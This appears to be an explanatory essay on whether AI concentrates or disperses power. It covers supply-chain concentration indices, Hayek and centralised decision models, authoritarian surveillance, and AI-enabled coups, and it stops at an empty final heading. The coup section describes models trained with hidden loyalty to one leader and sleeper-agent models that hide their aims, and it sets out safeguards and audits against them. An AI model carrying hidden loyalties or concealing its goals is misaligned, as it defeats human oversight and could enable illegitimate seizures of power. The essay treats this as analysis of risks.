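# Does AI centralise or disperse power, and how can a society find wise leadership through the transition?

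## What does it mean for AI to centralise or disperse power?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human intelligence, such as writing, programming and recognising images. The most capable systems at any given time are called frontier models. Companies train them using enormous amounts of computing power, or *compute*. Customers use most of these models over the internet, though some developers also publish models for anyone to download. Researchers and officials disagree about whether AI will concentrate power in a few companies, governments or people, or give many people abilities that used to require a large organisation.

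Many specialists fear that AI will centralise power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. They ranked centralisation of power among the five most severe risks and gave it more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy, so the estimate is better read as a measure of expert concern than as a forecast of any one event.

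*Power* means an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt this definition from the sociologist Max Weber and apply it to economic, political and military power, and to epistemic power, which is control over what people know and believe. *Centralisation*, or concentration, is a shift of control over a resource or decision towards fewer actors. *Decentralisation*, or dispersal, is a shift towards more actors who are independent of one another. The claim "AI is centralised" doesn't specify which resource or decision is controlled, so two people may argue about it because one is thinking of chip factories and the other of chatbot users, although both may be right.

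*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into use across people, firms and countries, as distinct from its invention. It can happen without dispersing control. If a billion people used a single company's model, the technology would have diffused widely, but that company alone would still decide how to train the next version.

### Development, service and control

People debating AI *takeoff*, the period in which AI systems become dramatically more powerful and change society, have usually asked whether it would be fast or slow. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, came to prefer a different spectrum, from a concentrated takeoff within one organisation in one country to a distributed takeoff across many organisations and countries. Speed doesn't determine which of these happens, because progress could be rapid in dozens of laboratories at once or slow in a single one. CeSIA, a French AI safety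 centre, likewise treats a takeoff's speed as separate from its "polarity", meaning how concentrated power is among AI systems.

Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, agreed that Ngo's spectrum matters but found its terms too vague, since "concentrated" can refer to at least three things. Development is concentrated if a handful of actors produce most of the leading models. Service provision is concentrated if few companies run models for customers. It can be dispersed even if development is concentrated, because a developer could license its model to hundreds of hosts. Control is concentrated if few people decide what AI systems do. In October 2024 Barnett judged that development was becoming concentrated, that there was moderately strong evidence that service provision was too, and that control was more diffuse because many users chose the tasks.

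The three can vary separately, as Barnett says, but they also depend on one another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A lawyer who uses a model to draft a contract controls the contract, but the company that can retrain the model, raise its price or close the lawyer's account has control at a higher level. Barnett's conclusion is persuasive about the lower level but has little bearing on the higher one, except where users run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify.

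### A measure of concentration

Economists often sum up concentration in a single number, the Herfindahl index (or Herfindahl-Hirschman index). Take each firm's share of the market, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. A monopoly scores 1, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to 0. Squaring the shares gives extra weight to big firms, so the largest firm here accounts for more than half of the index. The reciprocal, 1 ÷ 0.30, is about 3.3, so this market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 firms of equal size. If the two smallest firms merged, the index would rise to 0.34.

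Regulators usually write shares as percentages, so the scale runs to 10,000 points and a score of 0.30 becomes 3,000 (ProMarket, 2024). The US Department of Justice generally considers a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points, and highly concentrated above 1,800.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole chain of inputs behind AI. The right-hand column below gives the reciprocal of each score.

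| Layer | Index, in points | Equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium production (by country) | about 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Machines that print leading-edge chips | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

Concentration is modest near the customer and extreme near the raw materials. Akimitsu therefore argues that public debate has focused on the least concentrated part of the industry. That fairly describes these scores, though the bottom row depends heavily on what counts as use.

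### The layers in 2026

**Chip making.** Counterpoint Research (2026) puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the contract chip making market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung had 6%, SMIC 5%, UMC 4% and GlobalFoundries 3%. Those shares give an index of about 0.57, which is equivalent to a market with fewer than two equal-sized firms. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 72.5% in the second quarter, close to Counterpoint's 73% for the same period. Both firms' figures include chips for phones and other devices. For the most advanced chips alone, Stead and Hobbs put TSMC's share at around 90%.

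TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design, and a single company, Nvidia, also dominates the design of AI chips. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres.

**Data centres.** *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest AI data centre in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. This ranking doesn't show who owns the world's AI chips, but Epoch AI separately estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Stead and Hobbs say that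 Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds. This looks too high, since Epoch AI credits Meta with roughly a tenth of the world total, which leaves about 61% for the other four companies.

A company's share of compute also depends on whether we count what it owns or what it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts by use instead and puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the total between them. The estimate is tentative, mainly because Google and Meta do not disclose how they divide their chips between frontier models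 and other uses, such as ranking adverts.

**Frontier models.** Those five are one count of the leading developers. Akimitsu, who counts by usage, finds about a dozen providers, each with less than a fifth of the total. A much-quoted figure from a survey by Menlo Ventures suggests a more concentrated market. In 2025, three companies held 88% of business use of language-model interfaces, the connections through which a customer's own software calls a model. Menlo is a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, one of the three. However the three divide that 88%, the index would be at least 0.26, more than twice Akimitsu's 0.115.

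The two numbers probably measure different things, and neither is solid enough to rely on heavily. Akimitsu's is better documented, with data and code open to inspection, and the paper covers the whole chain on one scale. But if it measures usage by volume, a trivial query to a cheap model counts as much as a day of expensive programming work, and spending could be much more concentrated than queries.

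**Applications.** Firms that build products on top of models are far more numerous, and nobody has a proper census of them. The closest is *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to extract business relationships across the whole industry from more than 13,000 public documents. It found about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after dropping those that appeared only rarely. The total includes chip makers, investors and public bodies as well as application builders. The map misses private deals, and its coverage is best around the 36 model providers from which the search began.

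Everyday use is by far the most dispersed layer of AI, and falling prices are spreading it further. According to Epoch AI, frontier language models gained hundreds of millions of users soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. By late 2026, more than a billion people used AI.

**Income.** Income from AI has not spread as widely as its use. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in its latest quarter. Anthropic's annualised sales grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026 and reportedly reached $45 billion by May, but even that is a full year's revenue before costs, and it is less than Nvidia's profit for one quarter. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter, but it is harder to trace which people ultimately received that money, as a count of who gains from AI would have to do.

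**Armed force and public authority.** These aren't sold in a market, so there is no comparable figure. In a working state one government commands the army, so an index of lawful force would be 1 by design. Few people object to that, so long as voters can replace the leader and courts and officers can refuse unlawful orders. The important measure in this layer is how many people a leader still needs, and Stead and Hobbs warn that AI systems loyal to one leader could reduce that number.

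### What market shares leave out

How concentrated a market looks depends on where its boundary is drawn. Akimitsu cites Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues (2021), who found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. With AI, the choice is often between counting firms, which matters to a business choosing a supplier, and counting countries, which matters to a government that fears being cut off by a foreign power. Compute is unevenly divided between countries. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of it at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, though the estimate leaves out smuggled chips.

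High concentration doesn't prove that a firm has market power. The firm may hold a large share because it is better at the work, and that share becomes a problem when customers can't leave.

This kind of dependence may not show up in the index. If ten model developers each hold a tenth of the market, their index is a low 0.10, even if all ten rent their chips from the same company. In a similar case, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the whole of the Colossus 1 data centre from xAI, a direct competitor, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. The two appear as independent rivals in a table of model developers. Cen and colleagues map relationships because "dependencies create power", and seeing that power requires knowing who relies on whom.

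The price of an input doesn't show how much depends on it. Gallium is a tiny part of the cost of a finished system, so a rise in its price would hardly matter. Akimitsu points out that the danger is losing the supply altogether. The metal is not rare. It is a trace by-product of aluminium ores, and one country dominates the supply because it built the processing capacity, which other countries could also build, given time.

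Market shares don't measure the power to command. The US government has no share of the AI chip market, but Nvidia, which has most of it, has designed whole product lines for Chinese customers to fit within American export controls. A government can compel even a company that no competitor could threaten, and this may be easier when there are only a few companies to compel. So concentration in one layer can become power in another, even if the index for each layer doesn't change.

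Power can become more concentrated in one layer of AI while it disperses in another. Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, the five largest owners of compute raised their share from 63% to 71%, while AI reached many more users. Cen and colleagues found a similar pattern among organisations: the network of relationships grew more concentrated even as participants multiplied. Their index counts documented ties rather than sales, so a company that attracts heavy press coverage may look more central than it is. Still, the two trends are compatible, since most newcomers build on existing suppliers, and dispersal in one layer can therefore sometimes increase concentration in another.

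## Does AI make decisions from the centre more efficient?

Companies and governments have a reason to centralise decisions if the centre can make them better than people on the ground. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument that it usually can't. He was replying mainly to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued that a well-informed planning board could run an economy by setting prices and production targets.

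Hayek objected that no board could know enough. Many economic decisions depend on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle this week. Each person has only a small part of this knowledge, and it goes out of date quickly. Much of it is also lost when it is reported to a central office, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those small differences. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

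That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that prices provide it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and buyers everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them know why. Hayek accepted that one mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same result, but denied that any mind could have it all. His argument therefore depends partly on how much information people can record, send and process, which AI could change.

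### Two managers and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, built a simple economic model to work out what AI does to Hayek's argument. It has two local managers and a headquarters, which we can picture as two cafés and the head office of their chain. They go through three stages:

1. They agree who will own the cafés. Under central ownership headquarters owns both, and under local ownership each manager owns one.
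2. Each of them puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as a manager's work in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat.
3. The business earns money and they bargain over it.

Ownership matters because it affects bargaining power. A manager who owns her café could keep trading if talks with headquarters failed, so she can hold out for more of what her effort earns, which gives her a reason to make that effort. If headquarters owns the café, she can't keep trading without a deal, so she is in a weaker position to bargain.

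The model divides the money using the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution across all the orders in which the parties could have joined the business. Three parties can join in six orders. A given manager joins last in two of them, completing the group, and joins after headquarters but before the other manager in one. She joins before headquarters in the other three, where she adds only what she could earn alone because the managers can't team up without headquarters in the model. Her reward for extra effort is therefore a third of what the effort adds to the whole group, plus a sixth of what it adds when she works with only headquarters, plus half of what it would earn her on her own.

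The result depends on two quantities. The coordination multiplier, λ (lambda), is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of hers alone. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the value of her effort without headquarters as a fraction of its value when she and headquarters run her café together. It ranges from 0, if she can achieve nothing alone, to 1, if she can do just as well without headquarters.

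Suppose a little extra effort is worth *v* when the manager and headquarters run her café together. The whole-group part of her reward is the same whoever owns the cafés, so we can compare the rest:

Central ownership: λv/6

Local ownership: v/6 + αv/2

Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés. Above this threshold, therefore, all three parties invest more under central ownership and the business produces more (Proposition 1 of the model).

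If *v* = $60, λ = 1.8 and α = 0.2, λ exceeds the threshold of 1.6, so central ownership is better. The part of the manager's reward being compared is $18 under central ownership and $16 under local ownership. If α is 0.5 instead, the threshold rises to 2.5, which λ no longer exceeds. That part of her reward would then be $25 if she owned the café and $18 if headquarters did, so she would work harder as the owner, but headquarters would do less. Central ownership could still be better if headquarters' effort matters enough, because exceeding the threshold is sufficient but not necessary.

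Proposition 2 adds Hayek's objection by assuming that each café is useless without its manager's local knowledge, which she can't hand over. If headquarters and one manager now try to run both cafés, the second is worthless to them without the other manager's knowledge, so they have nothing to coordinate. The manager's $18 under central ownership falls to $10, while she would still get $16 or $25 as an owner. Headquarters' incentive is the same either way. Local ownership therefore produces more, however large λ is.

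### How AI moves the threshold

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this barrier by making it possible to record tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but cannot easily write down or hand over. AI can learn some of it from records of skilled people at work, such as transcripts, eye-tracking data and vehicle readings. Walmart's head office can now analyse detailed sales data from its tills, whereas Hayek thought that someone on the spot would know best about surplus stock. Once headquarters can copy what a manager knows, it can own both the café and the knowledge, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

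Recording everything is no help if nobody can digest it, so the model also covers processing capacity. If there are *N* similar cafés and headquarters can handle only *K* of them at a time, central ownership is sure to produce more when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, λ must be above 6.2 if a headquarters can handle two cafés, 1.78 if it can handle seven, and 1.24 if it can handle all ten. AI raises *K*, because one system can read hundreds of pages at once and look up facts in very large databases.

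The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also flow from headquarters to local businesses. In a franchise, headquarters holds much of the tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. A restaurant owner with advanced AI could forecast demand and manage stock without a big company's resources. In the model, this would raise α. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the threshold for two cafés would rise from 1.6 to 2.5, and coordination gains that once guaranteed that the centre would win might no longer be large enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move out from headquarters, but still expect the centre to win where local decisions depend heavily on one another.

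Neither paper measures λ or α in a real business, so we know from the model what the answer depends on, but not what it is. Goldfarb's point seems strongest for businesses like restaurants, whose branches can mostly operate independently. It is weaker for a delivery network, where a decision at one depot changes the right decision at the next. An owner also has less autonomy than she seems to if a supplier controls her AI.

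### Evidence from companies

Information technology was moving decisions to headquarters long before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how, in the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

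The wider trends they review also show business shifting to larger firms. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. The four largest retailers' share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

The two company histories are better evidence than the market trends because they show who made the decisions. A large firm can leave many decisions to its branches, and chains may have grown for other reasons, such as their power to bargain with suppliers. Almost all of this evidence predates generative AI. The most direct test would be whether firms centralise their decisions after adopting AI, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave to future research.

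*Skill Deprioritization* (Devigili, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) tracked job adverts from 1,820 listed American companies around the release of ChatGPT, comparing firms whose work was more exposed to generative AI with those less exposed. Demand at the more exposed firms fell by 21.3% for coordination skills and by 23% for skills in dividing work into tasks. It also fell for monitoring skills, but didn't change significantly for allocating tasks to people or resolving conflicts. This early evidence fits the idea that AI reduces the work needed for coordination, but it doesn't show who coordinates now. A firm that hires fewer coordinators may be passing their work up to head office or letting small teams do it themselves.

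Theorists disagree about how far the process will go. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) predicts that decisions will keep moving to the centre and that most workers will lose autonomy, except those who manage the AI. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) predicts that each manager will supervise more people at first, but that the number will level off if every subordinate still brings some decisions that a person has to review. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's terms, human review would cap *K*. A direct test would compare how much time supervisors spend on each subordinate's decisions in similar teams before and after automation.

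The evidence is much thinner at the scale of a whole economy. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) simulated economies with 150 industries and scored them on failures such as unmet demand and inequality, with lower scores better. A central planner averaged 0.10, an ordinary market 0.31, and a market with extra trading and hedging 0.27. But only the planner could use a map of which industries supply which, and in a typical run 41% of industries had no firm. The simulation also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. Fernández Salguero acknowledges these flaws and concludes that the results don't establish that planning is superior.

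### What still favours local decisions

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why some decisions could stay local even with very capable AI:

- **Rare cases.** Systems that learn from past data can fail in unusual situations, where a person on the spot may do better.
- **Delay.** A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover has to decide some things for itself. On Earth, trading systems and military drones may have to react within milliseconds.
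- **Law and preference.** Licensing rules require human doctors and pilots, competition law can block mergers, and people may want a human judge to pass sentence whatever a machine can do.

They add that local decisions may work better when conditions change fast. But they expect the exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

A more basic objection is that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of the Sony Walkman. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. People wanted it partly because it now existed. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) likewise reads Hayek as saying that markets produce new information as well as passing on what people already know.

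The Walkman example is a good argument for having many independent firms, because if a single planner had turned it down, nobody else could have made it. But it does little to support local autonomy inside a firm, since Morita led Sony and overruled the rest of the company.

The Cosmos Institute also doubts, less convincingly, that AI can replace a bank manager's sense that something is wrong with a borrower. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, but cars now drive themselves. The institute replies that driving is a narrow physical task while lending involves reading people's intentions, but this difference may only mean that lending will take longer to automate.

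We should be careful about generalising from firms to whole economies. A café chain that centralises badly loses customers to its rivals, and it buys its coffee at prices set by other people's decisions. An economy with one planner has neither check. Even if a thousand competing firms each centralised their own decisions, there would still be a thousand planners. Goldfarb also has doubts about drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of a firm.

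Even some AI companies appeal to Hayek. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* argues that organisations should own their AI and keep adapting it, because people keep producing new knowledge as they work. The company builds tools for customising models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the paper's contrast with chess and mathematics is useful. In those fields, AI can advance quickly without human help because the goal is fixed and there is no hidden local knowledge. On this view, a central AI could be excellent at proving theorems and still not know what a particular shop should stock.

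### Does AI favour dictatorships?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, had already applied similar reasoning to politics. He describes democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate them. In the twentieth century no central office could process all the information fast enough, which is one reason the Soviet economy lagged behind the American one.

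AI could reverse this, because it can process enormous amounts of information in one place and learns better from more data. A government that ignored privacy and pooled the records of a billion people would get better algorithms than a country with partial records on a million. If it forced everyone to have their DNA sequenced, it would have a great advantage in medical research. The dictator's old handicap, Harari concludes, "may become their decisive advantage". (Harari also worries that rulers will stop needing workers, but that is a separate argument.)

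In the café model's terms, Harari expects AI to raise *K* for an entire country. But being able to process more information only helps if the information is true.

Some evidence on measurement supports Harari, as sensors can evidently help a central government get round misreporting. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied what happened when China automated its air-pollution monitors. Reported levels of PM10, a type of particle pollution, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher, which suggests that the earlier figures had been too low.

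**Measuring people.** People, unlike air, change their behaviour when someone measures them. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) describes how Eddie Yang scored ten million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a Chinese company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reports that the more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurate the AI was. Frightened people censor themselves, so the system has fewer examples of dissent to learn from.

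Repressive governments can partly get round this by training their systems on data from democracies, as Yang and a co-author note in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*. But *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, by the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026), reports that in simulations this didn't make up for the bias in domestic data. Chinese internet users also keep inventing puns and code words that foreign posts don't contain. Chinese platforms therefore still employ human censors to judge ambiguous cases.

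**False alarms.** *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that when real threats are rare, even an accurate surveillance system produces mostly false alarms. A system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime, would probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct. Police who follow up every alarm waste time and anger the public, but if they make the system less sensitive, they miss real opponents.

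Better AI could greatly reduce this problem if the regime had honest data to build it with. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a million, the same search would produce about one false alarm. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic.

Honest data is hard to get when officials' careers depend on the figures. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials may hide trouble when their superiors demand stability, and exaggerate threats when their superiors demand vigilance. Officials can also misuse the system itself. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, officials there reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. A central analyst relying on those codes would have mistaken a political dispute for a health risk.

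AI could also mislead the rulers directly. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022, quoted in MediaPost) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI still helps dictators to identify known opponents and filter predictable content. People who believe they are always being watched may also censor themselves, even if the surveillance works badly. This makes a ruler more secure but less well informed, and Harari confuses being secure with being well informed. AI could make a dictatorship harder to overthrow without making it any better at running an economy.

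**Values.** Harari's comparison also treats government as a search for correct answers, when much of politics is about what to aim for. More data can show how many people a new clinic would treat, but it can't settle whether the clinic matters more than a school. Hayek similarly argued in 1945 that only individuals know the relative importance of their own ends. AI may get very good at predicting what people would choose, but predicting their choices doesn't give them a chance to refuse. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) argues that as AI makes competent-looking judgments easy to produce, legitimacy, the social authority that makes people accept a judgment as binding, becomes scarce.

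**AI outside the centre.** Finally, Harari focuses on what a central government could do with AI and largely leaves out what everyone else could do with it. Companies, universities and local councils in a democracy can use AI too, and hospitals can pool medical records with their patients' consent. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched the performance of teams without it. A country whose institutions all improve in this way keeps the advantage of trying many approaches at once. AI also needs computing power as well as data. China's government could pool the records of over a billion citizens, but Chinese companies own only a small share of the world's AI compute.

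## Could AI let a few people rule without needing everyone else?

Harari also worried that rulers will stop needing workers, which could happen whether or not AI makes rulers better informed. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, and any of them can refuse, work slowly or leave. Large public and private projects also depend on people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. If AI could do all of these jobs, leaders would no longer have to persuade people to do them.

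This dependence has also influenced how states treat their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly to argue that governments paid for schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Its examples include South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after two generations.

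Refusal matters most in a coup. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post from the AI safety group EuroSafeAI, notes that political scientists model coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. An officer who joins a failed coup may go to prison, and so may one who resists a successful coup. Officers therefore tend to back the side they expect to win. In a mature democracy they expect each other to stay loyal, so hardly anyone attempts a coup. A plotter with an army of obedient machines would not need to convince officers that the coup would succeed.

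Researchers have based three main arguments on this premise. They differ on who would end up in charge and whether anyone has to intend this outcome.

### Coups without soldiers

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that uses AI to do work that once needed many willing people. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this could happen even in established democracies. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and can control robots that replace soldiers. No such system existed at the time, though many researchers and company leaders thought one could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

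They identify three things that would make a coup easier:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** Suppose an army under pressure from a foreign rival replaces soldiers with robots. It trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but doesn't specify which comes first. If the head of state then gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out. A president could ask for this obedience openly, since commanding the armed forces is already part of the job.
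- **Hidden loyalty.** The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could build the same loyalty into its successor, and so on until the army bought one. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In 2025 the deception was crude and the training took a lot of technical work, so colleagues would probably have noticed. They might not if AI did the research.
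- **Exclusive access.** If everyone had equally good AI, rivals could keep each other in check. But companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they probably won't sell the most powerful tools for hacking or weapons design to the public at all. As AI replaces human researchers, a few executives could end up as the only people who know what their best system can do.

A plotter could use these advantages to command military robots, hack them or build a private force in secret. The force might not need to be large, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

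A leader could also take power more slowly, without any robots. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI workers, a president could investigate every opponent for minor offences while ignoring the same offences by allies. He could also use AI to replace the officials in an electoral commission, who might otherwise refuse an improper order or tell the press.

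Forethought recommends that developers train AI models to follow the law and refuse requests to insert hidden loyalties. Developers should also log how their staff use AI and let independent auditors examine the models' training data and inner workings. Governments should buy military AI from several developers and divide command of it, so that no single person directs enough machines to stage a coup. They should also avoid merging all frontier development into one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

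The three researchers admit that a determined leader could cancel many of these safeguards. They reply that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if given an easy chance, and that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. These points are more reassuring about company executives than about a president whose party controls the legislature and can change the law on military purchases.

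**Rival companies.** Competition makes some of these routes harder. If several developers have similar AI, they can test one another's models for hidden loyalties, and none has a decisive advantage in hacking. Forethought thinks the risk would be much higher with a single leading project, but still serious with several. Competition offers little protection against open loyalty, since a president could demand the same obedience from every supplier.

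**Physical bottlenecks.** A secret army needs factories, raw materials and chips. Since TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, a plotter would depend on an outside supplier. Forethought expects robots to do the manual work, and cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and could cost less than $1 after mass production. But somebody would still have to build the robot factories, and a government would almost certainly notice them. A plotter could avoid this problem by commanding or hacking military robots, but only if the state had already deployed them widely, and legislators can attach conditions to that deployment before it happens.

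Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues more generally that seizing power by force is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is disputing the idea that rogue AI will overthrow governments. His argument applies less to a head of state, who already commands the army and only has to stop it from disobeying.

### When a government doesn't live off its people

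A leader could also stay within the law but lose interest in the public. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare states that will live off AI with states that now live off oil. They argue that resource-rich states often neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from natural resources rather than taxes on people's work. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, its government and companies would likewise have little reason to invest in ordinary people.

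Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue by taxing workers. A policy that cuts their earnings by a tenth, such as closing half the technical colleges, would cost it roughly 8% of its revenue. If workers supplied only 10% of revenue, the same policy would cost it 1%, and it might easily save more than that by closing the colleges.

Kulveit and colleagues also write that in oil states, people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. An oil state still needs people to teach, build and guard things, so AI could weaken citizens further by doing that work too.

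Drago and Laine expect companies to replace their staff from the bottom up, which they call *pyramid replacement*. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior analyst's job better and faster for $10,000 a year. At first, most companies would hire fewer graduates rather than fire anyone. Later models would work better without interruptions from junior staff, and a recession or a bad quarter would give managers an excuse to lay people off. Middle managers would go next, then most of the senior ones, and a few boards might eventually replace the chief executive. At each step, companies that hesitated would risk losing business to faster competitors.

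Whether workers would lose their bargaining power depends on how much work AI leaves for them. In one scenario modelled by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, AI eventually takes over every task and wages collapse. In another, the share of tasks that only people can do falls sharply and then levels off, and wages drop steeply but later recover. The intelligence curse would therefore occur only if AI did nearly everything, and extensive but incomplete automation might not be enough.

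Replacing workers with AI could take a long time. Drago and Laine say that regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers could all delay it, and that jobs relying on prestige or personal relationships may last longer. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance of it automating all occupations by 2116. An occupation is largely a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording, and we shouldn't rely much on either date. Delay doesn't by itself change where the process leads, but it gives voters time to act while they still have economic influence.

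A state can become rich without its people's labour and still answer to them. Norway found a huge oilfield in 1969 and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. Its government takes most of the profits and saves them in a public fund. Botswana discovered diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, and has held regular elections ever since. In 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years. Both countries were already holding elections before the money arrived.

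These examples are good evidence that the curse isn't automatic, but they don't test the whole theory. Norway's government still needs Norwegians to work, pay income tax and staff the army. A government with sufficiently advanced AI might not need its citizens for any of this, and no country has ever been in that position.

Drago and Laine don't consider the outcome inevitable either. They recommend developing AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and eventually giving everyone AI that serves them personally. They also want to strengthen democratic institutions and protect society against AI catastrophes, partly because fear of catastrophe leads people to call for central control. There is a separate dispute about whether wider access would be safe.

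### Losing control without a plot

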